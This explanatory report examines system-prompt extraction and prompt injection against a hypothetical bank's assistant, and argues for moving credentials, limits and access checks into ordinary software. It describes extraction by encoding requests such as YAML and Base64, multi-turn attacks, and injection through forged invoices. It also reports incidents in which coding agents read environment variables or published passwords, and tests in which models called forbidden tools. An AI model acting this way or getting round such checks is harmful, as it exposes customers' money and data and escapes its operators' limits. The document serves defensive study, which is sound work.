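An output filter compares each reply with the prompt and blocks it if the two share a run of words, typically five. Nayan, Ji and colleagues tested such a filter on four small open-weight models in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). On Qwen 2.5, the PLeak attack copied 95% of prompts exactly without the filter and 11% with it. The average similarity in meaning between the extracted text and the prompt fell much less, from 0.99 to 0.61.

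The filter matches only exact words, so it misses paraphrases, translations and the disguised replies that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito used to get past it. They concluded that output filtering is not enough in general.

A filter can even confirm a guess. Suppose a customer gets the bank's assistant to repeat the customer's own sentences, each giving a different daily limit. If the filter blocks only the sentence with $5,000 in it, the customer learns that the limit is $5,000.

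*PromptKeeper* partly avoids both problems. It uses a statistical test to compare how likely the reply would be with and without the real prompt, so it can detect a leak even when the reply shares no exact words with the prompt. If the test finds a leak, the application discards the reply and generates another from a dummy prompt, which makes the defence harder for the attacker to notice. In the tests by Nayan and colleagues, exact copying fell to 1% or less on every model. PromptKeeper's researchers also found they had to guard against harmless questions, such as how the assistant can help, because the answers can reveal a good deal of the prompt. A customer who asked the bank's assistant how it can help might then get an answer that left out what it actually does.

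Models' own refusals have a similar weakness to filters. For *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, researchers at Keysight Technologies wrote 80 system prompts with confidential details and kept the 46 whose contents the models refused to reveal when asked directly. They then asked seven models for the same text in 13 other formats, and a separate model judged whether each reply leaked any of it. They repeated the test after a reasoning model had rewritten each prompt once. The rewritten prompts forbade partial or reconstructable disclosure and put confidentiality above any formatting request, but didn't mention particular encodings.

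These are the averages across the seven models for six of the formats:

| Requested format | Leaks before rewriting | Leaks after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| TOML (configuration file) | 77% | 30% |
| YAML (configuration file) | 75% | 37% |
| Leetspeak (digits in place of letters) | 44% | 12% |
| ROT13 (each letter moved 13 places) | 23% | 7% |
| Base64 | 13% | 1% |
| Morse code | 11% | 2% |

The rewriting helped far more on some models than others. With YAML, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked from only 4% of the rewritten prompts, but GPT-4.1-mini leaked from 63%. Llama 3 8B leaked slightly more often after the rewriting in three formats. Most of these models were small or old by 2026. The study counted a leaked fragment the same as a full copy, and it didn't check whether the rewritten prompts made the assistants refuse more ordinary requests.

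The formats that most often defeated refusals, such as configuration files, are also the ones a text filter is most likely to catch, because they can keep the prompt's sentences intact. Base64 and Morse code would get past the filter, but these models rarely leaked anything in them. Combining a filter with a rewritten prompt should therefore block more leaks than either alone. The advantage may shrink with stronger models, which are better at producing encoded text.

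### Detectors that watch the whole conversation

A bank can also look for extraction attempts in what customers type. Most detectors judge one message at a time, so they can miss an attacker who spreads the attempt over many innocent-looking questions. AdvGuard, the detector that Nayan and colleagues built, has three stages:

- A small language model gives each question a risk score from 0 to 1, and the application blocks questions that score above 0.8.
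- The program links each remaining question to the most similar earlier one in the session if the two are similar enough. It adds up the similarities within each linked group and picks out groups with unusually high totals, since someone rewording the same request will produce one.
- A neural network examines the pattern of links in those groups to tell extraction from ordinary repetition, such as a user revising an essay. If it detects extraction, the application blocks the rest of the session.

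AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of attack queries from four published attacks. It caught at least 94% of queries from LeakAgent, which uses a trained attacking agent, while two existing detectors caught about 35% and 71%. With AdvGuard between the attacker and the model, LeakAgent and PLeak copied at most 1% of prompts exactly, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds to each question, which a customer wouldn't notice.

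False alarms are a bigger problem. In realistic conversations, AdvGuard wrongly flagged between 1.34% and 3.42% of harmless questions, although another table in the paper gives 0% for two of the same three datasets. These rates sound low, but in the researchers' standard mix one query in ten was an attack. If one question in a thousand at the bank were an attack and AdvGuard caught them all, the share of alarms that were real would be

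0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0342) = 2.8%

at the higher rate and about 7% at the lower one. A customer who keeps rewording a question about a missing payment could lose the whole conversation.

AdvGuard may also act too late. Its conversation stages start only after 30 related questions, but JustAsk needed just one message for 33 of its 41 models. Only the risk score would apply to such an attacker. Alone, the score caught 69% of attacks in the conversation tests and at least 95% in five other tests. Nayan and colleagues didn't test JustAsk or ExtraHerO, and they exclude attackers who split their questions between accounts or hide them in documents. Splitting questions between accounts is easy on a free chatbot but harder at a bank, which checks the identity of everyone who opens an account.

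Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito expected in 2023 that an attacker with enough resources could get round any such classifier. Unlike the other defences, though, a detector alerts the bank to extraction attempts. The bank is then more likely to shut an attacker out after a failed attempt, which is when secrecy adds most to security.

### Replacing the text with numbers

A model converts each token into an embedding before processing it. Someone with access to the model can supply embeddings directly, including ones that match no word in any language. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) replaces a system prompt with a proxy made of such embeddings, which produces the same answers but makes no sense when the model tries to write it out.

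A program adjusts the proxy's numbers to minimise

(1/N) Σ L(answer with the original, answer with the proxy) + L(reply to an extraction request, decoy)

where the sum runs over N ordinary questions and L measures how far apart two texts are. The first term keeps the assistant's answers the same. The second trains the proxy so that anyone who asks for the prompt gets a fixed decoy, "Stop stealing the prompts!" The developer doesn't need to predict the attacker's wording, because the program trains on a simple request for the instructions and the result carries over to others.

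Zhuang and colleagues tried 193 published attack queries on 264 combinations of model and prompt. The ProxyPrompt defence protected 94.7% of the combinations, and the next-best defence, a five-word filter, protected 42.8%. They checked for leaks of meaning as well as wording, so a paraphrase of even one sentence could count. The prompts covered maths, role-play and text classification. A separate test used prompts of 834 tokens, which is short for a commercial product.

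*System Vectors* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) encodes the instructions as vectors inside the model, according to Nayan and colleagues, so the input contains no prompt text for the model to repeat. Both methods require access to the model itself. A bank that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can send only text, so it would need the provider to offer either method.

Neither method can hide what the assistant does. ProxyPrompt aims to keep the assistant's ordinary answers the same, and output2prompt reconstructs prompts from such answers. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), which presents an earlier method of the same kind, gives a small example. Extraction requests recovered the full text of a prompt that made the model talk like a pirate. When the prompt was obfuscated, they got only a brief reply in character, which didn't reveal the instructions but still showed that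 the model was playing a role.

Rules that rarely apply are safer from this kind of inference, but the conversion may lose them. ProxyPrompt uses 100 ordinary questions to train the proxy, 20 of which it sets aside for checking. If none of them involves a large payment to a new recipient, the training does not require the proxy to keep the bank's fraud alert. The bank would have to add such cases and test for them afterwards.

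Researchers disagree about how well these methods preserve an assistant's usefulness. Zhuang and colleagues report that ProxyPrompt preserves it. Yang and colleagues tested System Vectors and prompt obfuscation, but not ProxyPrompt, on prompts from real applications. They found that both methods protected the text well but made the assistants less useful. PromptKeeper also made them less useful. Four ways of adding protective wording did little harm to usefulness but gave limited protection.

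### What customers and auditors lose

Defences can make an assistant refuse questions it should answer. The detailed instruction that Zheng and colleagues tested warns the model about translation, requests for structured output, urgency and flattery, all of which appear in ordinary messages from a bank's customers. A customer might ask for the transfer limit in Spanish, say the payment is urgent and thank the assistant for its help. The instruction produced an 18% improvement, but the researchers didn't measure how often it made models refuse harmless requests.

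Some defences work by misleading people. One common method puts a fake prompt in front of the real one, so that the model recites the fake. The rewritten prompts in the encoding study include an instruction not to acknowledge that the secret exists. Misleading people may be harmless when the secret is a password. It is worse when a customer asks whether the bank told the assistant to recommend its own credit card, and the assistant describes made-up instructions that don't mention cards. Honest users are more likely than attackers to believe the answer, because attackers know to check it.

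These defences also make auditing harder. Outsiders find it harder to check a published prompt by extraction, and with ProxyPrompt even the bank's own staff can't read the instructions the model is following. They can keep the original text, but a regulator who reads it has to trust that the proxy that replaces it has the same effect. Changing a rule also means training the proxy again, so a correction that used to take minutes may take much longer. AREA is better in this respect because it leaves the readable prompt in place.

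The greatest danger is that developers will trust a defence that doesn't work. A successful extraction produces no error message, and the application handles the reply like any other. A developer who tries a few obvious requests, gets refusals and moves on may never find out that a request for a configuration file works. About half of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' survey had an instruction against disclosure, so their developers had presumably thought about the problem. Vendors may not fix it either. All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as vulnerabilities, which they rated as medium severity.

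The encoding study gives an example of how this trust can be misplaced. It hardens a prompt containing a secret key by adding stricter rules around the key instead of removing it. A developer who copied this approach on GPT-4.1-mini would see the prompt pass a direct test, but the model still leaked from most of the hardened prompts when asked for YAML.

### Who gains from a partial defence

A partial defence can be worth having for a company protecting commercial value. A rival who recovers 15% rather than 50% of the distinctive terms in the bank's complaint instructions has to redo more of the work. Showing that it took precautions could also help the bank in a trade-secret case. The bank would probably do best to start with a carefully worded instruction and a filter, because these are cheap and keep the prompt readable. It could add a detector if it has staff to review the alarms.

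A defence that usually works is a poor way to protect an authorisation rule. Suppose the bank's payment software accepts any value in the `staff_approval_id` field, so that only customers' ignorance of the field prevents misuse. If each extraction attempt has a 5% chance of revealing it, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

and can then tell everyone else. Lowering the chance to 1% still leaves 18%. Even a perfect defence would leave the bank exposed to someone who guesses that the field exists, so the payment software has to check the ID anyway.

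A partial defence is more useful for the fraud alert at $1,500. If it hides that threshold from nine in ten thieves, the bank can still catch some of those nine.

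## Which controls still hold once the configuration is known

Defences against extraction only make leaks rarer, so the bank needs to know which of its protections would survive one. A simple way to find out is a disclosure test, in which the bank considers what would break if it published the assistant's whole hidden context on its home page, including the tool schemas and retrieved policy.

The test applies SecureFlag's advice, to assume that users could see anything the model can, to a particular application. It works well for secrets but isn't enough for rules, since an attacker can break a rule without having read it. For each rule in the prompt, the bank should also name the software that would stop someone from breaking it.

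Suppose the bank built the first version of its assistant in a hurry and left every decision to the model. The payment service carries out any transfer that arrives with a valid key, and the record-lookup tool opens any customer's file. The five items in the prompt would then get these ratings:

| Item | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tone instruction | Informational | Customers learn that the bank likes short, polite answers |
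| Transfer limit | High | No software checks the limit, so anyone who gets past the model can empty an account in a day |
| Refusal rule | Critical | The lookup tool opens any record, so one successful injection can expose other customers |
| Transfer-tool schema | Medium | Outsiders learn exact function and field names, which help them aim an injection |
| API key | Critical | Anyone can call the payment service without using the assistant |

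The key is the only item rated critical because of the disclosure itself. The ratings for the limit and the refusal rule are due to missing checks. Hiding the prompt better would therefore help most with the key, which is also the easiest item to remove from the prompt.

### Moving the key

In a rebuilt assistant, the model writes a transfer request and passes it to a separate service that the bank runs. This service attaches the API key and forwards the request. The model never receives the key, so customers can't get it to reveal the key.

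Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a design of this kind that their company, Corvic, sells. An agent names a connector, such as GitHub, and a trusted service adds the credential, but only to requests sent to that connector's address. The researchers ran code in the agent's environment to look for the credential. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code contained no key. The researchers found no sign of the credential in the responses from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, in the environment's settings, or in the usual file locations.

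All 16 checks had the expected result, but this was a small test of the researchers' own product, and they didn't try harder attacks such as redirecting a request to another address. One connector failed because the service put the key in the wrong part of the request. The key didn't leak, but the failure shows that somebody still has to set up each connector correctly.

Moving the key out of the prompt doesn't help much if the agent can read the new location. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a settings file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, where developers often store keys. It then leaked live passwords.

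Keys can also return to the model's input by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents. Debug logging caused 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it found. A script prints a key to help its programmer find errors, and the agent's software then feeds the printed text to the model. An attacker could have used 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately. The bank's new service therefore also has to keep the key out of its error messages.

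A key in the prompt is at risk even if no customer extracts it, because the application sends the prompt to the model's provider with every request. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts containing decoy credentials and web addresses to AI services. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the decoys revealed three breaches at providers. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that outsiders used the decoy Amazon cloud credentials.

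In November, Together AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies, disclosed that an intruder had downloaded stored samples of its customers' prompts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's own coding agents had published the password to the collection. The intruder then tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Because the intruder took the prompts from storage, even a model that refused every extraction attempt wouldn't have protected those secrets.

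### Checking the limit where the money moves

In the rebuilt assistant, the transfer service records how much each customer has sent that day. It accepts a new transfer only if

T + a ≤ 5,000

where T is the day's total so far and a is the amount of the new transfer, both in dollars.

Suppose a customer has already sent $4,200, and someone persuades the model to request another $1,500. The service calculates

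4,200 + 1,500 = 5,700

and rejects the transfer. It can also tell the model that $800 remains, so that the assistant can give the customer a useful answer. The result is the same whether the attacker has read the prompt or not. Splitting the payment doesn't help either. A transfer of $800 would go through and bring the total to $5,000, and the service would then reject the remaining $700.

The total has to come from the service's own records, because an attacker could manipulate the model into reporting that the customer had sent nothing. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives another reason to keep such counts outside the prompt, which is that an agent's transcript may lose or repeat entries when the agent retries a step or returns to an earlier one. *TraceGrant* (2026) applies the same idea to longer tasks with a ledger of an agent's remaining budget.

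The service also has to handle each customer's transfers one at a time. Otherwise, two chats could each request $800 at the same moment. Both checks would start from the $4,200 already sent and pass, and the customer would have sent $5,800. Banks solved this problem long before LLMs, so the safest choice is probably to send the assistant's transfers through the same checks as every other transfer.

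The prompt can still include the limit so that the assistant can answer questions about it. If the bank lowers the limit to $3,000 and forgets to update the prompt, the assistant will tell customers the wrong limit, but they won't be able to send more than $3,000.

### Using the session to control access to records

When a customer logs in, the bank's server starts a session that records who they are. In the first version of the assistant, the lookup tool had a field for a customer number, which the model filled in. Only the refusal rule kept one customer from seeing another's records.

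The rebuilt tool has no field for the customer's identity. The service takes the identity from the session and returns only that customer's records. If a user persuades the model to look up a neighbour's balance, the service still returns the user's own balance.

The transfer tool needs a similar check, because the model still fills in `source_account`. The service has to confirm that this account belongs to the logged-in customer. The bank should also use the session to filter retrieved documents before adding them to the model's input. The refusal rule can remain in the prompt, where it helps the assistant decline politely.

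Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that an LLM have no more privileges than the parties interacting with it, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. For the bank, that limit is normally the customer's permissions. But when the assistant reads a payment reference that a fraudster wrote, some of its input comes from someone with no right to access the account. The assistant would be safer without the transfer tool at that point.

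### Giving the model fewer tools

The bank could tell the model which tools to use for each task or remove the others. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared these options on 200 tasks designed to tempt a model into using a tool it wasn't allowed to use. In one task, a user claimed to be the chief financial officer and told an analytics agent to override its access controls and refund $5,000. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

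| Model | No restriction | Allowed tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design because a separate program gave each model only its permitted tools, then checked every call before passing it on in case the model named a tool that wasn't on its list. Building the filtered list took about 1.5 milliseconds.

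The failure rates for prompts are probably higher than a bank would see in normal use. Uppala's main experiment required the models to call a tool every time, so they couldn't refuse. When free to refuse, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases where its permitted tools couldn't do the job, whether or not the forbidden tools had been removed. All three models were also small or old by late 2026, and Uppala tried only one wording of the instruction.

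Removing forbidden tools limits the damage a model can do by mistake, but it doesn't stop the model from misusing the permitted ones. In the same test, Llama called a tool for 71% of the requests it couldn't fulfil, even with the filtered list.

A bank's assistant needs only a read-only tool to show a customer recent transactions. Without a transfer tool, it can't send money even if a payment reference contains a prompt injection. Ordinary software should decide when to add the transfer tool, for example when the customer presses a "send money" button. If the model could add the tool on request, an injection could cause it to do so.

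SecureFlag also advises developers to keep authorisation requirements and role hints out of tool descriptions. The bank should therefore remove the `staff_approval_id` field from the schema. When a transfer needs approval, the transfer service can hold it until a member of staff approves it on a separate screen. The model has no part in approval, so its configuration doesn't need to describe the process.

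The tone instruction stays where it was. A competitor might copy it, but no protection depends on it.

### Judgements that software can't replace

Some instructions can't be written as a check like T + a ≤ 5,000. The bank may want its assistant to avoid giving investment advice, to speak gently to someone whose husband has just died, and to notice when a customer's messages read as though a scammer is dictating them. The model has to judge what the conversation means while it writes, so these instructions need to stay in the prompt.

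OWASP recommends detecting and preventing harmful content in systems outside the LLM. The external system is often another model, called a classifier, which checks whether the customer's message or the assistant's reply breaks a rule. A classifier adds a second obstacle for attackers. The bank can also update it without changing the assistant, and can keep the classifier's instructions out of the assistant's input, where a customer might extract them.

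But a classifier can make mistakes, and it may make the same ones as the assistant. The chance that both miss a harmful reply is

P(both miss) = P(assistant misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the assistant missed)

Suppose the assistant and the classifier each miss 10% of harmful replies. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of harmful replies will get past both. If the classifier uses a similar model and misses 60% of the cases that fooled the assistant, 6% will get past both. The bank can measure this overlap by testing the classifier on conversations that have already fooled the assistant.

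Classifiers also block harmless messages. For example, one that looks for investment advice may stop the assistant from explaining what a certificate of deposit is. A stricter threshold catches more real advice but also blocks more of these explanations, so the bank has to choose a balance. The transfer limit involves no such trade-off, because the service can always add two numbers correctly.

In *PolicyGuide* (2026), an agent can't use a tool that changes records until a separate model decides that the request meets the policy's conditions. That model must rely on facts confirmed by tools, and on the user's consent where the policy requires it. This should help against an attacker like CRAFT, which might falsely tell an airline's agent that it had bought insurance, because the airline's records would show that it hadn't. However, the block fails if the model wrongly approves a request.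 A bank should use this method for policies too complicated to write as code, and keep its transfer limit in ordinary software.

### Rating a reported leak

If a researcher sends a bank 3,000 words of the bank's system prompt, the security team should rate the report by any secret or broken control it reveals, not by its length.

| What the report contains | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt, with every rule enforced by other software | Informational | The researcher can't do anything new |
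| The names and fields of tools whose calls the bank checks | Low | The names make attacks slightly easier to write |
| One sentence showing that the transfer service accepts any approval ID | High | The approval check doesn't work |
| A working API key and no other text | Critical | The key gives direct access to the payment service |

To rate a leaked rule, the team can try to break it from a test account. If the transfer service rejects a payment over the limit, the leak is harmless. If the payment goes through, the service lacks a check, which the team should add before worrying about the prompt. A leaked key needs replacing at once, and its rating depends on what the key allows. The bank should also change a leaked fraud-alert threshold, though the loss is modest. The bank's lawyers and product managers should handle lost commercial value, which doesn't affect the security rating.

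Microsoft has moved towards this approach. Microsoft (2023) listed prompt extraction as a vulnerability and rated it by how sensitive the prompt was, but its current classification doesn't count extracting a service's system prompt as a vulnerability. It rates a prompt injection critical if an attacker can use it to steal another user's data, or to perform privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something first, the rating drops to important. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays researchers up to $30,000 for finding flaws, lists attempts to leak the system prompt among the reports that typically earn nothing.

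This rule suits a company that keeps secrets out of its prompts. A company that can't be sure of this should read each leaked prompt before closing the report, because it might contain a live password. Alibaba and Baidu, which rated the leaks on their platforms as medium severity, had reason to be more cautious because outside developers had written the prompts.

Yang and colleagues sorted the leaked prompts in their survey by what they revealed besides the application's main task and rules.

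| Additional content | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% |
| Private documents | 4.7% |
| Developers' personal details | 2.9% |
| Credentials and other access details | 1.6% |
| Rules for defending the underlying model against attack | 0.8% |

These shares add up to 15.1%, so at least 84.9% of the leaks, or about 900 applications, exposed only the main task and rules. Most of these leaks would probably get an informational rating. But Yang and colleagues didn't test whether other software enforced the rules, so some of the prompts may have revealed a missing check.

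### Documented incidents

Few documented incidents fit the scenario security frameworks warn about, in which a leaked prompt exposes a working credential or a rule that no other software enforces. The clearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who found access details in roughly 17 applications, but their study doesn't describe anyone misusing those details.

Yang and colleagues also cite two published vulnerabilities in which a prompt leak was part of a more serious attack. In the coding agent Windsurf, an attacker could use details from the prompt to abuse a poorly protected tool for reading URLs and steal files containing passwords and other settings. In an email assistant (CVE-2024-5184), crafted messages could expose the system prompt and bypass controls on the assistant's actions. In both cases, the failed tool or control was a more serious flaw than the leak. An attacker who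 guessed that Windsurf had such a tool might not have needed the prompt.

Keeping the system prompt secret may not keep the rest of the configuration secret. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an authorised test in which a company's support assistant never revealed its system prompt but leaked its tool calls, internal procedures and safety classifier's output.

Agents sometimes publish what look like credentials without an attacker extracting them. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings resembling API keys from 101 agents, though some may be examples or fakes. OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (August 2026) recorded a flaw at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that let researchers recover API keys and passwords from encrypted records of models' reasoning. People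 had publicly posted logs containing these records, presumably believing nobody could read the records.

Far more keys leak through ordinary code than through prompts. Kenney and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian's count of about 23.8 million secrets added to public GitHub projects in 2024, though some may not have worked. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported a case, not involving a prompt, in which an xAI employee published a key that could have let anyone use the company's private models for two months. A bank that worries about its API key should search its code as carefully as its prompts.

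None of these accounts describes someone using a rule from a leaked prompt to steal money. Such thefts may go unreported, or thieves may not need the prompt. Either way, the main argument for moving rules into other software is that people can easily get models to ignore instructions, for which there is much better evidence.

### When an authorised assistant is misled

These checks can't stop an assistant from being misled into an action that its limits allow. Suppose the customer with $800 left of today's $5,000 limit asks the assistant to pay a plumber's emailed invoice, but a fraudster has changed the account number on it. The assistant requests a $700 transfer to the fraudster. The transfer service allows it because the customer is logged in, the money comes from their own account, the task requires the transfer tool, and the day's total stays within the limit.

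The objection is correct. It describes what security specialists call a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong person. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes LLMs as "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but there is no equivalent fix for LLMs. Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own product. They score both the risk from secrets pasted into prompts and the risk from indirect prompt injection at 25 out of 25 without the product, and judge that it reduces the first to 4 but the second only to 12.

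More detailed checks can catch some of these attacks. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that permission to use a payment tool is too broad if the model can choose any recipient. In its defence, a separate model plans the task from only the user's request and the tool schemas, before the agent reads any outside content. *AgentCap* (2026) tracks where each value in a request came from. Its banking policy can allow a payment the user asked for and reject one to a recipient that appeared only in a document.

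The plumber's invoice is a hard case for this approach because the customer wants the assistant to take the account number from a document. A policy that forbids this would block honest invoices along with forged ones. The bank could instead have the transfer service show the customer the recipient from the actual request and ask for confirmation, so the model can't misstate who will be paid. Some customers will still approve payments on forged invoices, as people did before AI assistants.

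The bank can also limit how much each mistake costs. If a fraudster targets n customers, misleads the assistant with probability p and takes at most L dollars from each, the expected loss is at most

n × p × L

With 1,000 customers, a 2% success rate and the full $5,000 limit, the maximum expected loss is $100,000. If the bank limits the assistant's payments to new recipients to $500, the maximum falls to $10,000. Secrecy can affect only the success rate, p. Even if a leaked prompt doubled p to 4%, the expected loss with the lower limit would be at most $20,000, a fifth of the maximum with a secret prompt and the original limit. These figures are invented. The bank can set the limit, L, itself but can only estimate p.

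For some tasks, even the reduced risk will be too high. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM. The bank could let its assistant fill in the transfer form and leave the customer to check the account number and press "send".
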